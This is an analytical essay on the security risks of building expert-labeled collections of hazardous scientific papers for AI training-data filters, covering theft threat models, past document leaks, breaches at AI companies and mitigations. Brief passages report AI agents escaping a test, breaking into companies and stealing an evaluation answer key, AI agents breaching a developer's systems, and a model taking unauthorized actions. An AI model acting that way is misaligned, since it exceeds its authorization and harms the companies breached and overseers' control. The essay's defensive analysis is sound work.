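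Published laboratory trials don't cover the newest models. Marshall and colleagues observe that such trials are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what they can test. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the model's maker, Reflection, describes a small trial that compared novices using Beam with novices using another model, Kimi K3. Participants planned a hypothetical project but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but a small sample with one extreme result can't establish that. The company says laboratory trials for more capable models are in their early stages.

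In the meantime, developers rely on judgment. Anthropic thinks its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. According to a review by MCNAIR, the company also treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons. These judgments are reasons for caution, but they don't measure what novices can do in a laboratory.

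Even a large gain in the laboratory might not produce an equally large increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected other obstacles to remain. Their estimate deserves little weight, because experts and experienced forecasters in a survey had expected 27% of the AI group in the 2025 trial to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that actually did.

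Models still seem weakest at the expert judgment in the bottom rows of Jia and colleagues' table. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. They then graded each agent's choice against what the scientists had decided. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their answers, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not know when to use it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar weakness on tasks that call for an expert's sense of the best approach. (The scientists' own choices may not always have been the best ones, so a low score isn't always a mistake.)

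Automated laboratories could also replace some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and direct the machines that perform it. The person making the request doesn't need to know how to do the work. But other people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, fixed some breakdowns and interpreted some results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. OpenAI separately reports that an AI system made one DNA-copying procedure 79 times as efficient, though human scientists still set up and ran the experiments. In both cases, someone other than the person asking supplied the laboratory skill. A company that runs an automated laboratory can refuse a customer, but that safeguard is missing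 when someone has the skill to do the work themselves.

Better help with the practical work would make good information more valuable, because a novice's chance of success is his chance of having the right plan multiplied by his chance of carrying it out. Suppose a corpus raises his chance of having the right plan from 50% to 90%. If he has a 5% chance of carrying it out, the corpus adds 2 percentage points to his chance of success. If a tutor or an automated laboratory raises that 5% to 40%, the same corpus adds 16 points. This is a good reason not to treat today's skill barrier as a permanent excuse for handling a collection carelessly.

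However, a tutor good enough to guide his lab work would probably improve his plan too. If it gave him an 85% chance of the right plan without any corpus, the corpus would again add only 2 points. Models in 2026 have stopped making some planning errors, but they still have difficulty choosing what to try next. So far, AI seems to be replacing collections of papers faster than it is replacing experienced scientists.

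## What is such a collection worth to a thief or a leaker?

The danger from a stolen corpus depends on how much the selection and labels would help the thief, how likely the theft is, and where the copies go next.

Once a developer has compiled scattered papers into one collection, a single intrusion can yield all of them. The intruder needs little time or storage. Li and colleagues' biology forget corpus comes to about 150 million tokens, or 600 megabytes at roughly four characters per token, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. A bare list of the papers with their labels would take up less than a megabyte, small enough to email.

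A thief can copy the collection and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Anyone who has a copy can easily make more. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally released 512,000 lines of code from its programming tool Claude Code, and within hours people had posted copies all over a code-hosting site, according to the agency Digital Applied. A company can quickly make stolen passwords useless by changing them, but a stolen collection would still show which papers are dangerous.

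Staff can lock and monitor a single collection, which is an advantage for security, but the collection needs guarding only because the developer gathered the papers in one place.

### Estimating the harm

A developer can estimate the risk by multiplying four numbers:

expected added harm = chance of loss × chance that the collection reaches someone able and willing to misuse it × increase in that person's chance of success × harm if he succeeds

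The increase is the gain over working from public sources, including whatever AI models he could use anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the corpus has a 1% risk of theft each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Suppose also that a stolen copy has a 5% chance of reaching someone able and willing to use it, that it raises his chance of success by 2 percentage points, and that success would kill 100,000 people. Then:

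0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 10 expected deaths

This is an average. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the corpus makes no difference, and in the remaining case 100,000 people die.

Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, but a developer knows some of them much better than others. The developer can learn something about its chance of loss by hiring people to attempt a break-in. The harm could plausibly be a hundred times larger or smaller than the example assumes, so the total is not a measurement.

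The formula is more useful for comparing situations. For example, if the developer and its contractors keep five copies in separate places, each with its own 1% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in ten years rises from 10% to about 40%. The expected harm roughly quadruples, even though the corpus is no more useful to anyone. If a thief puts the corpus online, several people may misuse it, so the formula should use the expected number of such people, which can be greater than 1, instead of the chance of reaching one.

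### Who might take it

The people best able to steal a corpus tend to gain the least from it. A developer should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of thief and add up the results. The numbers below are invented too, and again assume that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people:

| Thief | Chance of theft in ten years | Chance it reaches someone able and willing | Increase in chance of success | Expected deaths |
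|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 10% | 10% | 0.01 points | 0.1 |
| A small group | 0.5% | 50% | 2 points | 5 |
| An extortionist | 4% | 10% | 2 points | 8 |
| An insider | 2% | 5% | 2 points | 2 |

An advanced state can break into most companies if it tries hard enough, but it already employs specialists who could label the papers themselves. Although it is the most likely thief in the table, it accounts for less than 1% of the expected harm. A poorer state with few specialists would gain more from the labels and might be willing to buy a copy. A small group that wants to build a weapon could gain a lot if it has some laboratory skill, but most such groups don't have anyone who can break into a well-defended company.

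The extortionist wants money and has no use for the papers. He still accounts for more than half of the expected harm, because he may sell the corpus to anyone who pays, or publish it if the owner refuses to pay. Paying him doesn't solve the problem, since he can keep a copy. His demand depends on how badly the owner wants to avoid embarrassment, so its size isn't a guide to the danger. It could be large even if the labels would help nobody.

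An insider knows which files matter and has permission to read them, so there may be no break-in to detect. He might take them to a new employer. He might also leak them in protest, to prove that the company has been careless with dangerous material, and doing so would make that material public.

Different numbers would change the ranking, but in every case a thief with no interest in weapons can do a great deal of harm by passing the collection on.

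### Two lists that got out

Two American lists that became public are fairly close to a labeled corpus, because many of the things on them were never secret.

Each year the United States must declare its civilian nuclear sites and activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In May 2009 the White House gave Congress a 266-page draft of the declaration, and on June 1 the Government Printing Office put it online by mistake. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a review by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, traces part of the error to two offices of the House of Representatives, which wrongly decided that the printing office could publish the document. Their staff didn't recognize the phrase "Sensitive but Unclassified" or know how to handle material marked that way. The printing office then proofread the draft without raising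 any concern.

The document included maps of where nuclear fuel was kept. The Obama administration said that most of the information was already public (PBS News Hour, *List of U.S. Nuclear Sites Mistakenly Released on Web*, 2009). The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, agreed that nothing in the document was classified, but he worried that it could be an "easy locator" for stores of uranium (Hebert, *Gov't posts sensitive list of US nuclear sites*, 2009). He was worried that the document would save someone effort, which Quist had rejected as a reason for secrecy.

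Anyone who downloaded the list could have gained from it, but nobody is known to have used it. Officials at three agencies told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) added that none of the listed sites needed extra protection afterwards. FAS was surprised that GAO nevertheless accepted that the document was sensitive and called for strict new procedures.

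Stricter procedures can make sense even after a harmless mistake, but FAS has the stronger argument about this list. Officials would have had good reason to move material or add guards if they had thought the list helped attackers, and they did neither. This is good evidence that an official collection of mostly public facts can get out without much harm. It is weaker evidence about a labeled corpus, because guards and fences still protect a nuclear site after everyone knows where it is, while dangerous knowledge has no such protection once someone has found it.

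The other list was secret because of what officials had chosen to put on it. The Department of Homeland Security kept a list of foreign sites whose loss could seriously hurt the United States. In February 2009 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton sent a cable marked secret to American diplomatic posts, asking them to help update the list. WikiLeaks published the cable in December 2010. In *Open Source Design 02* (2011), Manaugh counted 259 facilities on the list. They included oil pipelines, undersea cables, mines, shipping lanes and an Australian laboratory that was the only supplier of an antidote to rattlesnake venom, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. calls a WikiLeaks posting a hit list for al-Qaeda* (2010).

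Many of these sites were hardly hidden, since a pipeline is easy to see and the laboratory's customers knew where it was. The list newly revealed that American officials considered each one critical, much as a label on a public paper reveals that an expert considers it dangerous. Manaugh described these places as "a stealth geography", too scattered for anyone to interrupt all at once and suddenly exposed by the list. Clinton's request also shows how keeping such a list accurate can increase the risk of a leak. To improve the list, the government had to consult people all over the world, any of whom could leak it.

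The day after the release, a Pentagon spokesman called it "damaging" and said it gave adversaries valuable information, according to 6abc's *WikiLeaks reveals sites critical to US security* (2010). He declined to discuss details, and one day was too soon to observe any effect. Apparently nobody has since publicly linked an attack to the list.

### Three archives of weapons work

Three other exposures involved documents that were secret to begin with, so they are weaker evidence about the danger of gathering public text. But they show how collections get out and what happens to the copies.

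After invading Iraq, the US government held 48,000 boxes of captured documents. In March 2006, at the urging of Republicans in Congress, it opened a website to publish them, hoping to show how dangerous Saddam Hussein had been. The material ran to millions of pages, mostly in Arabic, according to KPBS's *U.S. Site Suspended for Posting Nuclear Documents* (2006). FAS's *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* points out that officials had reviewed the documents and cleared them for release.

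That autumn, scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained that some of the papers contained sensitive nuclear information. Officials quickly removed two, according to *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006). Nuclear experts were worried about a dozen or so documents on the site. Two weeks after the complaint, *The New York Times* reported their concerns, and the government closed the site. An IAEA official later told *Arms Control Today* that the agency's inspectors had also been concerned (*Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*).

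Some of the nuclear material reportedly went beyond what people could easily find online, so the danger came from a few documents rather than from compiling the collection. The site was close to the opposite of a labeled corpus. Even at 100 pages each, the dozen documents would have made up less than a thousandth of the collection's pages, and the reviewers responsible for catching such papers had missed them. The newspaper's report got the site closed, but it also worked somewhat like a label, because anyone who had already saved the files could learn from it that they contained something worth finding. No one has publicly identified a person or government that used the documents.

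The second archive belonged to the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's nuclear weapons program and sold nuclear technology abroad. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized over 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners, a Swiss father and two sons who had worked with him. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) revealed that the files included designs more advanced than the one investigators had found in Libya. American intelligence apparently broke the encryption only in 2007, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?*.

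The Swiss government destroyed the files it held, but *Worry over fate of nuclear-bomb data* (2008) reported that investigators had also traced the designs to the network's computers in Dubai, Malaysia and Thailand. A senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people who had them. Albright thought the designs would have suited Iran and North Korea and feared that the network had sold them long before, though nobody has publicly confirmed a buyer.

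The network did sell Libya nearly complete plans for an older and simpler weapon. Albright and Rietz describe how the three Tinners pleaded guilty in a Swiss court in 2012 and admitted knowingly assisting Libya's nuclear weapons effort. The sale is the clearest harm in any of these cases. But the network supplied far more than documents, and Libya gave up the project without building a bomb, which fits the evidence that plans alone don't bring a buyer much closer to a weapon.

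Iran's case was a deliberate theft, and gathering the documents in one place helped make it possible. Iranian officials had moved records of their past nuclear weapons work to a warehouse in a commercial district of Tehran. They did not guard it around the clock, because guards might have made the neighbors or foreign spies curious. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, Israeli intelligence had learned of the plan to move the files and began monitoring the transfer in early 2016 (FDD 2019).

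In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs from Iran's nuclear archive, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Archive*. This was only about a fifth of the archive, but the Israelis were confident that they had a representative sample because many of the documents gave an overview of the whole program, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. A thief who finds such documents can leave most of an archive behind, and the list of labels gives much the same kind of overview of a corpus.

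American officials already knew the outline of Iran's earlier weapons research, but the archive added a lot of detail and indicated that the work had gone further by 2003 than the IAEA had concluded. Israel gained from the theft and shared all the stolen files with the IAEA, the United States and other governments, as the Belfer Center explains. There is no public sign that the documents helped anyone build a weapon. The theft harmed the Iranian government because the files were evidence of what it had done. A stolen corpus could hurt an AI company in the same way. It would record which papers the company had recognized as dangerous, and a critic could check whether the company's models had learned them anyway.

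Two of these five collections became public because their own government put them online after officials looked at them and saw nothing wrong. An estimate based only on hackers and spies would leave out that kind of mistake.

### What intruders have reached at AI companies

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. The agents got in through software that Anthropic bought from other companies for administrative and sales work.

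*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages in which staff discussed advanced models. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), relaying *The Washington Post*, adds that the systems held some business contacts for customers and partners and some basic account records. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company says it detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It has found no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

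Neither side's public statements mention training data or a labeled corpus, so the incident can't show whether a thief could have reached one. It does show that some of a company's defenses can be much weaker than others. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent days failing to break into the company's own software before it turned to the purchased tools. These agents might have failed to reach a corpus on a well-protected research server but still obtained a spreadsheet of labels attached to a staff message.

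Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the intrusion's importance for national security, broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He concluded that the researchers had found a real problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

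*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an unnamed Trump administration official worried that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. China's government could probably have done it anyway, so small groups are the greater worry. Cathedral has raised $160 million, so it isn't a typical small group, but if AI agents do most of the work of breaking in, other people can use agents too. Raising the small group's chance of theft in the table from 0.5% to 4% would raise its expected deaths from 5 to 40.

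Eight weeks before Cathedral's disclosure, Axios reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Contractors may be easier targets than the developers. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor and thousands of other companies used. The bad versions were available for only about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), based on court filings and the hackers' own claims, describes about four terabytes of stolen data: 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and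 roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents.

It is less clear how much the hackers learned about Mercor's customers. The Next Web reported that they might have obtained the customers' criteria for selecting data and procedures for labeling it. Fortune (2026) described the reports about customers' datasets as unconfirmed. According to teiss, Mercor later said the effect on customers' data was limited because many of them work on their own systems. Meta stopped using Mercor. No report mentions weapons-related text among the stolen files, but a 600-megabyte corpus would be only about one part in 7,000 of a theft this size, so a thief could easily take it without knowing what it was.

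A hacking group called Lapsus$ then offered the data for sale. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives the alleged price as $1 million for nonexclusive use and notes that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the price equals about 16 hours of their pay. Stolen labels can cost far less to buy than to make, and a nonexclusive sale lets the seller sell them again. The most likely buyer of a stolen hazard corpus might even be another AI developer that wanted to build its own filter, which would do little harm. But each new buyer could also pass the corpus on.

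Confidential files can be exposed without a hacker. In 2025 reporters at *Business Insider* found 85 documents belonging to Scale AI, another data-labeling company, that anyone with the link could open. The documents totaled thousands of pages and included training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. An instruction manual for labeling dangerous papers could be more useful to a thief than a list of the labels, because it would help him judge papers that the labelers never saw. Visitors could also edit some of Scale AI's files. Someone who altered the instructions for a hazard corpus could cause a filter to miss a whole subject.

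Scale AI also accused an insider in September 2025, when it sued Mercor and a former executive who had moved there. It alleged that he had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including plans for a large customer, and shared them with his new employer. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported the complaint, which is one side's account. If the complaint is accurate, the motive was to win business, and the same motive could lead an employee to take a valuable set of labels to a rival.

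A thief might also find a dangerous model more useful than a collection of dangerous text, because a capable model can find papers, explain them and answer questions. In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because it thought the model could enable serious cyberattacks. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). A person familiar with the group said that it used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reported that knowledge from an earlier data breach had helped the group get in, so a theft of harmless-looking records can lead to a more serious one. But a company that discovers an intruder can shut off access to a model on its own servers,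 which it can't do with a stolen corpus.

### No known theft of a hazard corpus

Apparently, no one has publicly reported the theft of a labeled corpus of dangerous text. The nearest case is from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, broke into at least five companies and took the answers to an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to Semafor. Like a labeled corpus, an answer key is a prepared collection of sensitive material. The table does not include AI agents taking a test among the possible thieves.

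The lack of a reported theft is very weak evidence that none has happened. Companies rarely say whether they hold such a corpus, so outsiders wouldn't know what to look for. Mercor notified its experts of a breach in June 2026 because hackers had taken their personal information (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). A list of dangerous papers contains no personal information, so its theft wouldn't give the owner that reason to tell anyone. The owner might also have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing the theft would confirm to every buyer that the stolen list was genuine. A state that stole such a list would have no reason to announce it either.

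There also hasn't been much time for a theft to happen. Suppose ten companies had each held a corpus for three years, for a total of 30 years of exposure. Even if each corpus had a 9.5% risk of theft per year, there would still be a 5% chance of no thefts in that time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only half of all thefts became public, a risk of 19% a year would be equally consistent with no publicly known thefts. The earlier example assumed a risk of 1% a year. At 9.5%, a given company would have a 63% chance of having its corpus stolen within ten years.

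## Which choices in building the collection change the added risk?

A developer who can't rule out theft can still make the collection less worth stealing by removing or separating the texts, labels, grades and experts' comments. However, some obvious precautions remove only the parts that a thief needs least.

### Links instead of documents

A developer could keep only each paper's catalog number and label, and download the text again whenever the filter needs retraining. This protects very little, because the papers are already public. A thief who takes the list still gets the experts' selection and can find the papers through a university library. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) describes a harmless case in which sending labels is also enough. To teach image recognition to a machine with a slow connection, the sender transmits less than a megabyte of labels for pictures the machine already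 has, instead of a whole dataset.

Another option is to store an embedding of each document, a list of numbers that a model computes to summarize the content. The published dataset for *BioFirewall*, a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, contains embeddings, labels and accession numbers but no genetic sequences (Mahaboob Ali et al., 2026). However, accession numbers are catalog numbers in sequence databases, so anyone can use them to look up the sequences that are public. Embeddings without accession numbers would reveal less, but a thief could still match them against public papers, as with a list hashed without a key.

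Builders who keep only embeddings also miss later gains in accuracy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained classifiers on the embeddings of several language models to spot medical text. The F1 score was 0.812 with the first model and rose to 0.894 with better ones. Each new model had to process the original text, so a team that had kept only the first embeddings would have been stuck at 0.812.

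### Grades, comments and wrong labels

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on yes-or-no labels. Their method doesn't use severity grades, so a developer who follows it could delete them without making the classifier less accurate. Someone who stole the collection would then lose the quickest way to find the most dangerous papers.

Filters also work surprisingly well with coarse labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that labeling whole sentences or documents, instead of individual word fragments, produced filters that were only slightly worse. Wrong decisions by the classifier did much more harm. Flipping some of its decisions at random made filtering considerably less effective, even when this added only a few errors. The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. Removing more text and training a larger model can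 partly make up for a poor classifier, but the model then does somewhat worse on everything else.

Having experts write comments is useful, at least for a while, because if two experts disagree about a paper, their reasons help a third decide who is right. Once the developer has used the comments to correct the labels, it can delete the comments or keep them on paper in a safe. Deleting them makes later audits harder, because nobody can check why an expert flagged a paper five years earlier.

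A developer can also shuffle the papers, including the harmless ones, and store the labels on a separate system, as the idea of scrambling Halperin's titles suggests. The two files need to be combined only during training. A thief who stole only the papers would have to rely on an AI model's judgment instead of the experts'.

### Splitting the collection by topic

Splitting a corpus by topic across four separate systems limits a single break-in to a quarter of it, but also gives thieves four targets. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of theft over ten years, the same as the undivided corpus had. Thieves would then steal an average of 0.4 parts. If each part is worth a quarter of the whole, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10% of the corpus's value, the same as before the split.

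Splitting therefore helps only if each part is worth less to an attacker than its share of the whole, or is harder to steal than the whole. The first condition would hold if the danger came from combining topics. But someone planning harm may need only one method from one topic, so a single part could be worth nearly as much to him as the whole corpus, and splitting would increase the risk. The second condition is more promising because each part needs fewer staff, so fewer insiders could leak it.

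A strict division would probably do little harm to the filter. O'Brien and colleagues used Li and colleagues' computer-security texts as examples of what their biology filter should leave alone, and a strict division would prevent that. But ordinary computing articles could probably also teach the filter that "virus" has two meanings.

Marshall and colleagues instead divide their test questions by severity and plan extra vetting for anyone who wants the most dangerous set. This gives the most dangerous questions the strictest protection, but storing them separately also reveals their severity to anyone who breaks into that system.

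### Deleting the documents after training

Deleting the corpus shortens the time during which anyone can steal it. If the risk of theft is 1% a year, a corpus kept for six months has a 0.5% chance of being stolen, compared with about 10% for one kept for ten years. The developer gets this benefit only if contractors delete their copies too and no backups remain.

The trained classifier remains, and it encodes much of the information in the labels. A thief could use it to score public papers by how closely they resemble the hazardous examples, but a high-scoring paper wouldn't necessarily be especially useful for a weapon. The thief would also have to collect the papers and sort out the false alarms.

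A developer who deletes every labeled paper can check what the classifier missed only by using the classifier itself. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to choose training text and to sort documents for some of their tests. They warn that the two steps may share blind spots, so they also tested on outside collections. Keeping a sample of the labeled papers is a reasonable compromise. O'Brien and colleagues used 20,119 expert-chosen papers and reserved 2,444 of them for a final test, so a developer in their position could delete the other 88% and still measure errors.

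Deleting the corpus would also make it hard to retrain the filter when the science changes or someone notices an overlooked subject. If the developer keeps a list of links to rebuild the corpus, a thief can use the list to do the same.

A developer who wants to keep the full corpus can restrict how people use it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "trusted research environments", in which approved researchers run their programs where the data is stored and take away only checked results. They also suggest limits on downloads, alerts for unusual activity such as a large download shortly before an employee leaves, and decoy records that reveal a break-in when someone opens them.

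They caution that training large models in such an environment may take special computing facilities. That objection is weak for a filter, because training O'Brien and colleagues' classifier took about 0.02% as much computation as training one of their language models. The harder problem is that Bloomfield and colleagues would not let anyone take out a model trained on highly hazardous data, so the classifier would have to stay inside and the developer would have to bring in billions of web pages for it to filter.

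### Holding fewer examples

Using a smaller corpus may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) summarizes a Google Research project that replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts. The resulting model's agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher. The researchers repeatedly asked experts about the cases that were hardest for the model, instead of choosing cases at random.

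This method might also make the corpus less useful to a thief, because the hardest cases are near the line between hazardous and harmless, and a thief would want clearly hazardous papers. But a few hundred examples may not cover weapons-relevant text, which spans many sciences and kinds of writing, and the project doesn't show that they would.

A developer with few expert labels might use a weaker classifier to label the rest of its data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a classifier for word fragments outperformed the weak classifier that labeled its training data, but a classifier for whole documents did not. This gives a developer that wants to hold few expert labels a reason to filter word fragments rather than whole documents.

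A developer can build a classifier without holding any documents at all. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, written so that the agency could share it with a private company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations with Claude. A thief would get the list but no selection of papers. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged no harmless ones. In real use, though, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

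Chen and colleagues got a similarly disappointing result when their prompted classifier made the real filter worse. They suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, and that a classifier can learn the nuances from labeled examples. If they are right, a developer without labeled examples loses accuracy on the cases that are difficult to judge.

### What publication can reveal

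A developer can also reveal which documents it selected without publishing the corpus. If a training dataset and its filtered version are both public, anyone can compare them to find every document that the filter removed. Many training datasets start from public web collections, so releasing only the filtered version may have the same effect.

This comparison reveals more when the filter is more accurate. If most of the removed documents are false alarms, a reader still has a lot of sorting to do, but if nearly all are hazardous, they are close to a labeled corpus. If the filter removes single passages instead of whole documents, the comparison would even show which sentences were hazardous.

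The Deep Ignorance release page lists the original datasets for both stages of training, and describes the one for the final stage, with 89 million documents, as "not filtered". O'Brien and colleagues withheld the filtered data, so nobody can find the removed documents simply by comparing the two versions. But they also released their filtering code, and anyone who can run the same filter on the original documents can see which ones it removes. Withholding the filtered data therefore offers limited protection.

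This probably matters little for O'Brien and colleagues. They explain in a blog post that they could be fairly open because the knowledge they filtered is a proxy and "not unsafe in itself". The text they removed also contains a lot of harmless material. Neither reason would apply to a developer that trained a precise filter on truly hazardous papers, and that developer should consider the data and the code together when deciding what to publish.

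In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) give a detailed plan for dividing sensitive material between open and restricted release. They tested five AI systems with 480 prompts that disguised requests for dangerous biomedical information, and graded the 2,400 responses from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a complete procedure). The open release is to include outlines of the scenarios, prompt templates with the sensitive details removed, the grading rules, the analysis code and the overall results. Researchers who want the original prompts or the worst responses must explain their purpose, their affiliation and how they will protect the data, and may receive only the part they need.

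The researchers handle each response according to its grade. They can generally share grades 0 and 1 after a routine check, may have to black out parts of grade 2, and keep grade 3 out of the open release. Their reported rates imply about 1,530 responses at grades 0 and 1, 810 at grade 2 and 57 at grade 3, so they withhold only about 2% entirely. Other researchers can check the statistics without seeing the dangerous text, but need permission to repeat the experiment with the original prompts.

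Zhu and colleagues also allow grades and other labels to be released without the text. This works because the responses aren't public, so a grade of 3 doesn't lead a reader to any text. A corpus of published papers needs its labels withheld, because readers can already get the papers and could use the labels to find the dangerous ones.

### A corpus of 20,000 papers

Suppose a developer collects 20,000 published papers, and experts give each one a hazard label, a severity grade and a comment. We can compare the choices using the formula for expected harm. As before, assume a 10% chance of theft within ten years, a 5% chance that a stolen copy reaches someone able and willing to use it, and 100,000 deaths if that person succeeds.

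Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full corpus raises a thief's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Storing links instead of text lowers this to 1.8 points, because he has to fetch the papers. Removing the grades and comments lowers it to 0.5, because he no longer knows which few papers matter most. The developer then deletes everything after six months except 2,000 test papers, which are worth a tenth as much as the whole set. The thief might also take the classifier, which adds 0.2 points.

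| Version (each adds to the one above) | Expected deaths from the papers and labels | Expected deaths from the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, grades and comments, kept ten years | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Links instead of text | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No grades or comments | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| All but 2,000 papers deleted after six months | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |

Removing the grades and comments reduces the added risk the most and barely harms a yes-or-no filter. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the classifier, which the developer needs. Once the grades and comments are gone, starting with 2,000 papers instead of 20,000 would prevent only about 0.1 more expected deaths, which is a poor reason to accept a less accurate filter.

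The filter's benefit could be much larger than any of these totals. The corpus has only a 0.5% chance of reaching a dangerous person (10% × 5%), while anyone can use a public model. Suppose one person able and willing to build a weapon would ask the model for help in those ten years. The filter would prevent 11 expected deaths if it lowered his chance of success by only 0.011 percentage points. For the most careful version, 0.0014 points would be enough.

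The filter may not lower an attacker's chance of success at all if he can switch to an equally good unfiltered model or give the filtered one the missing papers. In that case, even the most careful version of the collection does more harm than good.

The corpus's benefit is also limited to what it adds to a filter the developer could have built without it. Chen and colleagues removed a third of their model's above-chance accuracy on weapons questions without starting from any expert-labeled documents. O'Brien and colleagues, who started from expert-chosen proxy papers, cut average accuracy on two stricter tests from 39.7% to 29.9%, or about two-thirds of the way to chance. The models and tests were different, so the gap doesn't measure the value of expert labels, but the second result does show that proxy papers can support a fairly strong filter. The developer could find out what hazardous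 papers add to proxy papers by building one filter with them and another without, then comparing the models trained on the filtered data. If both models score about equally low on tests of hazardous knowledge, the developer has no good reason to keep the hazardous papers.
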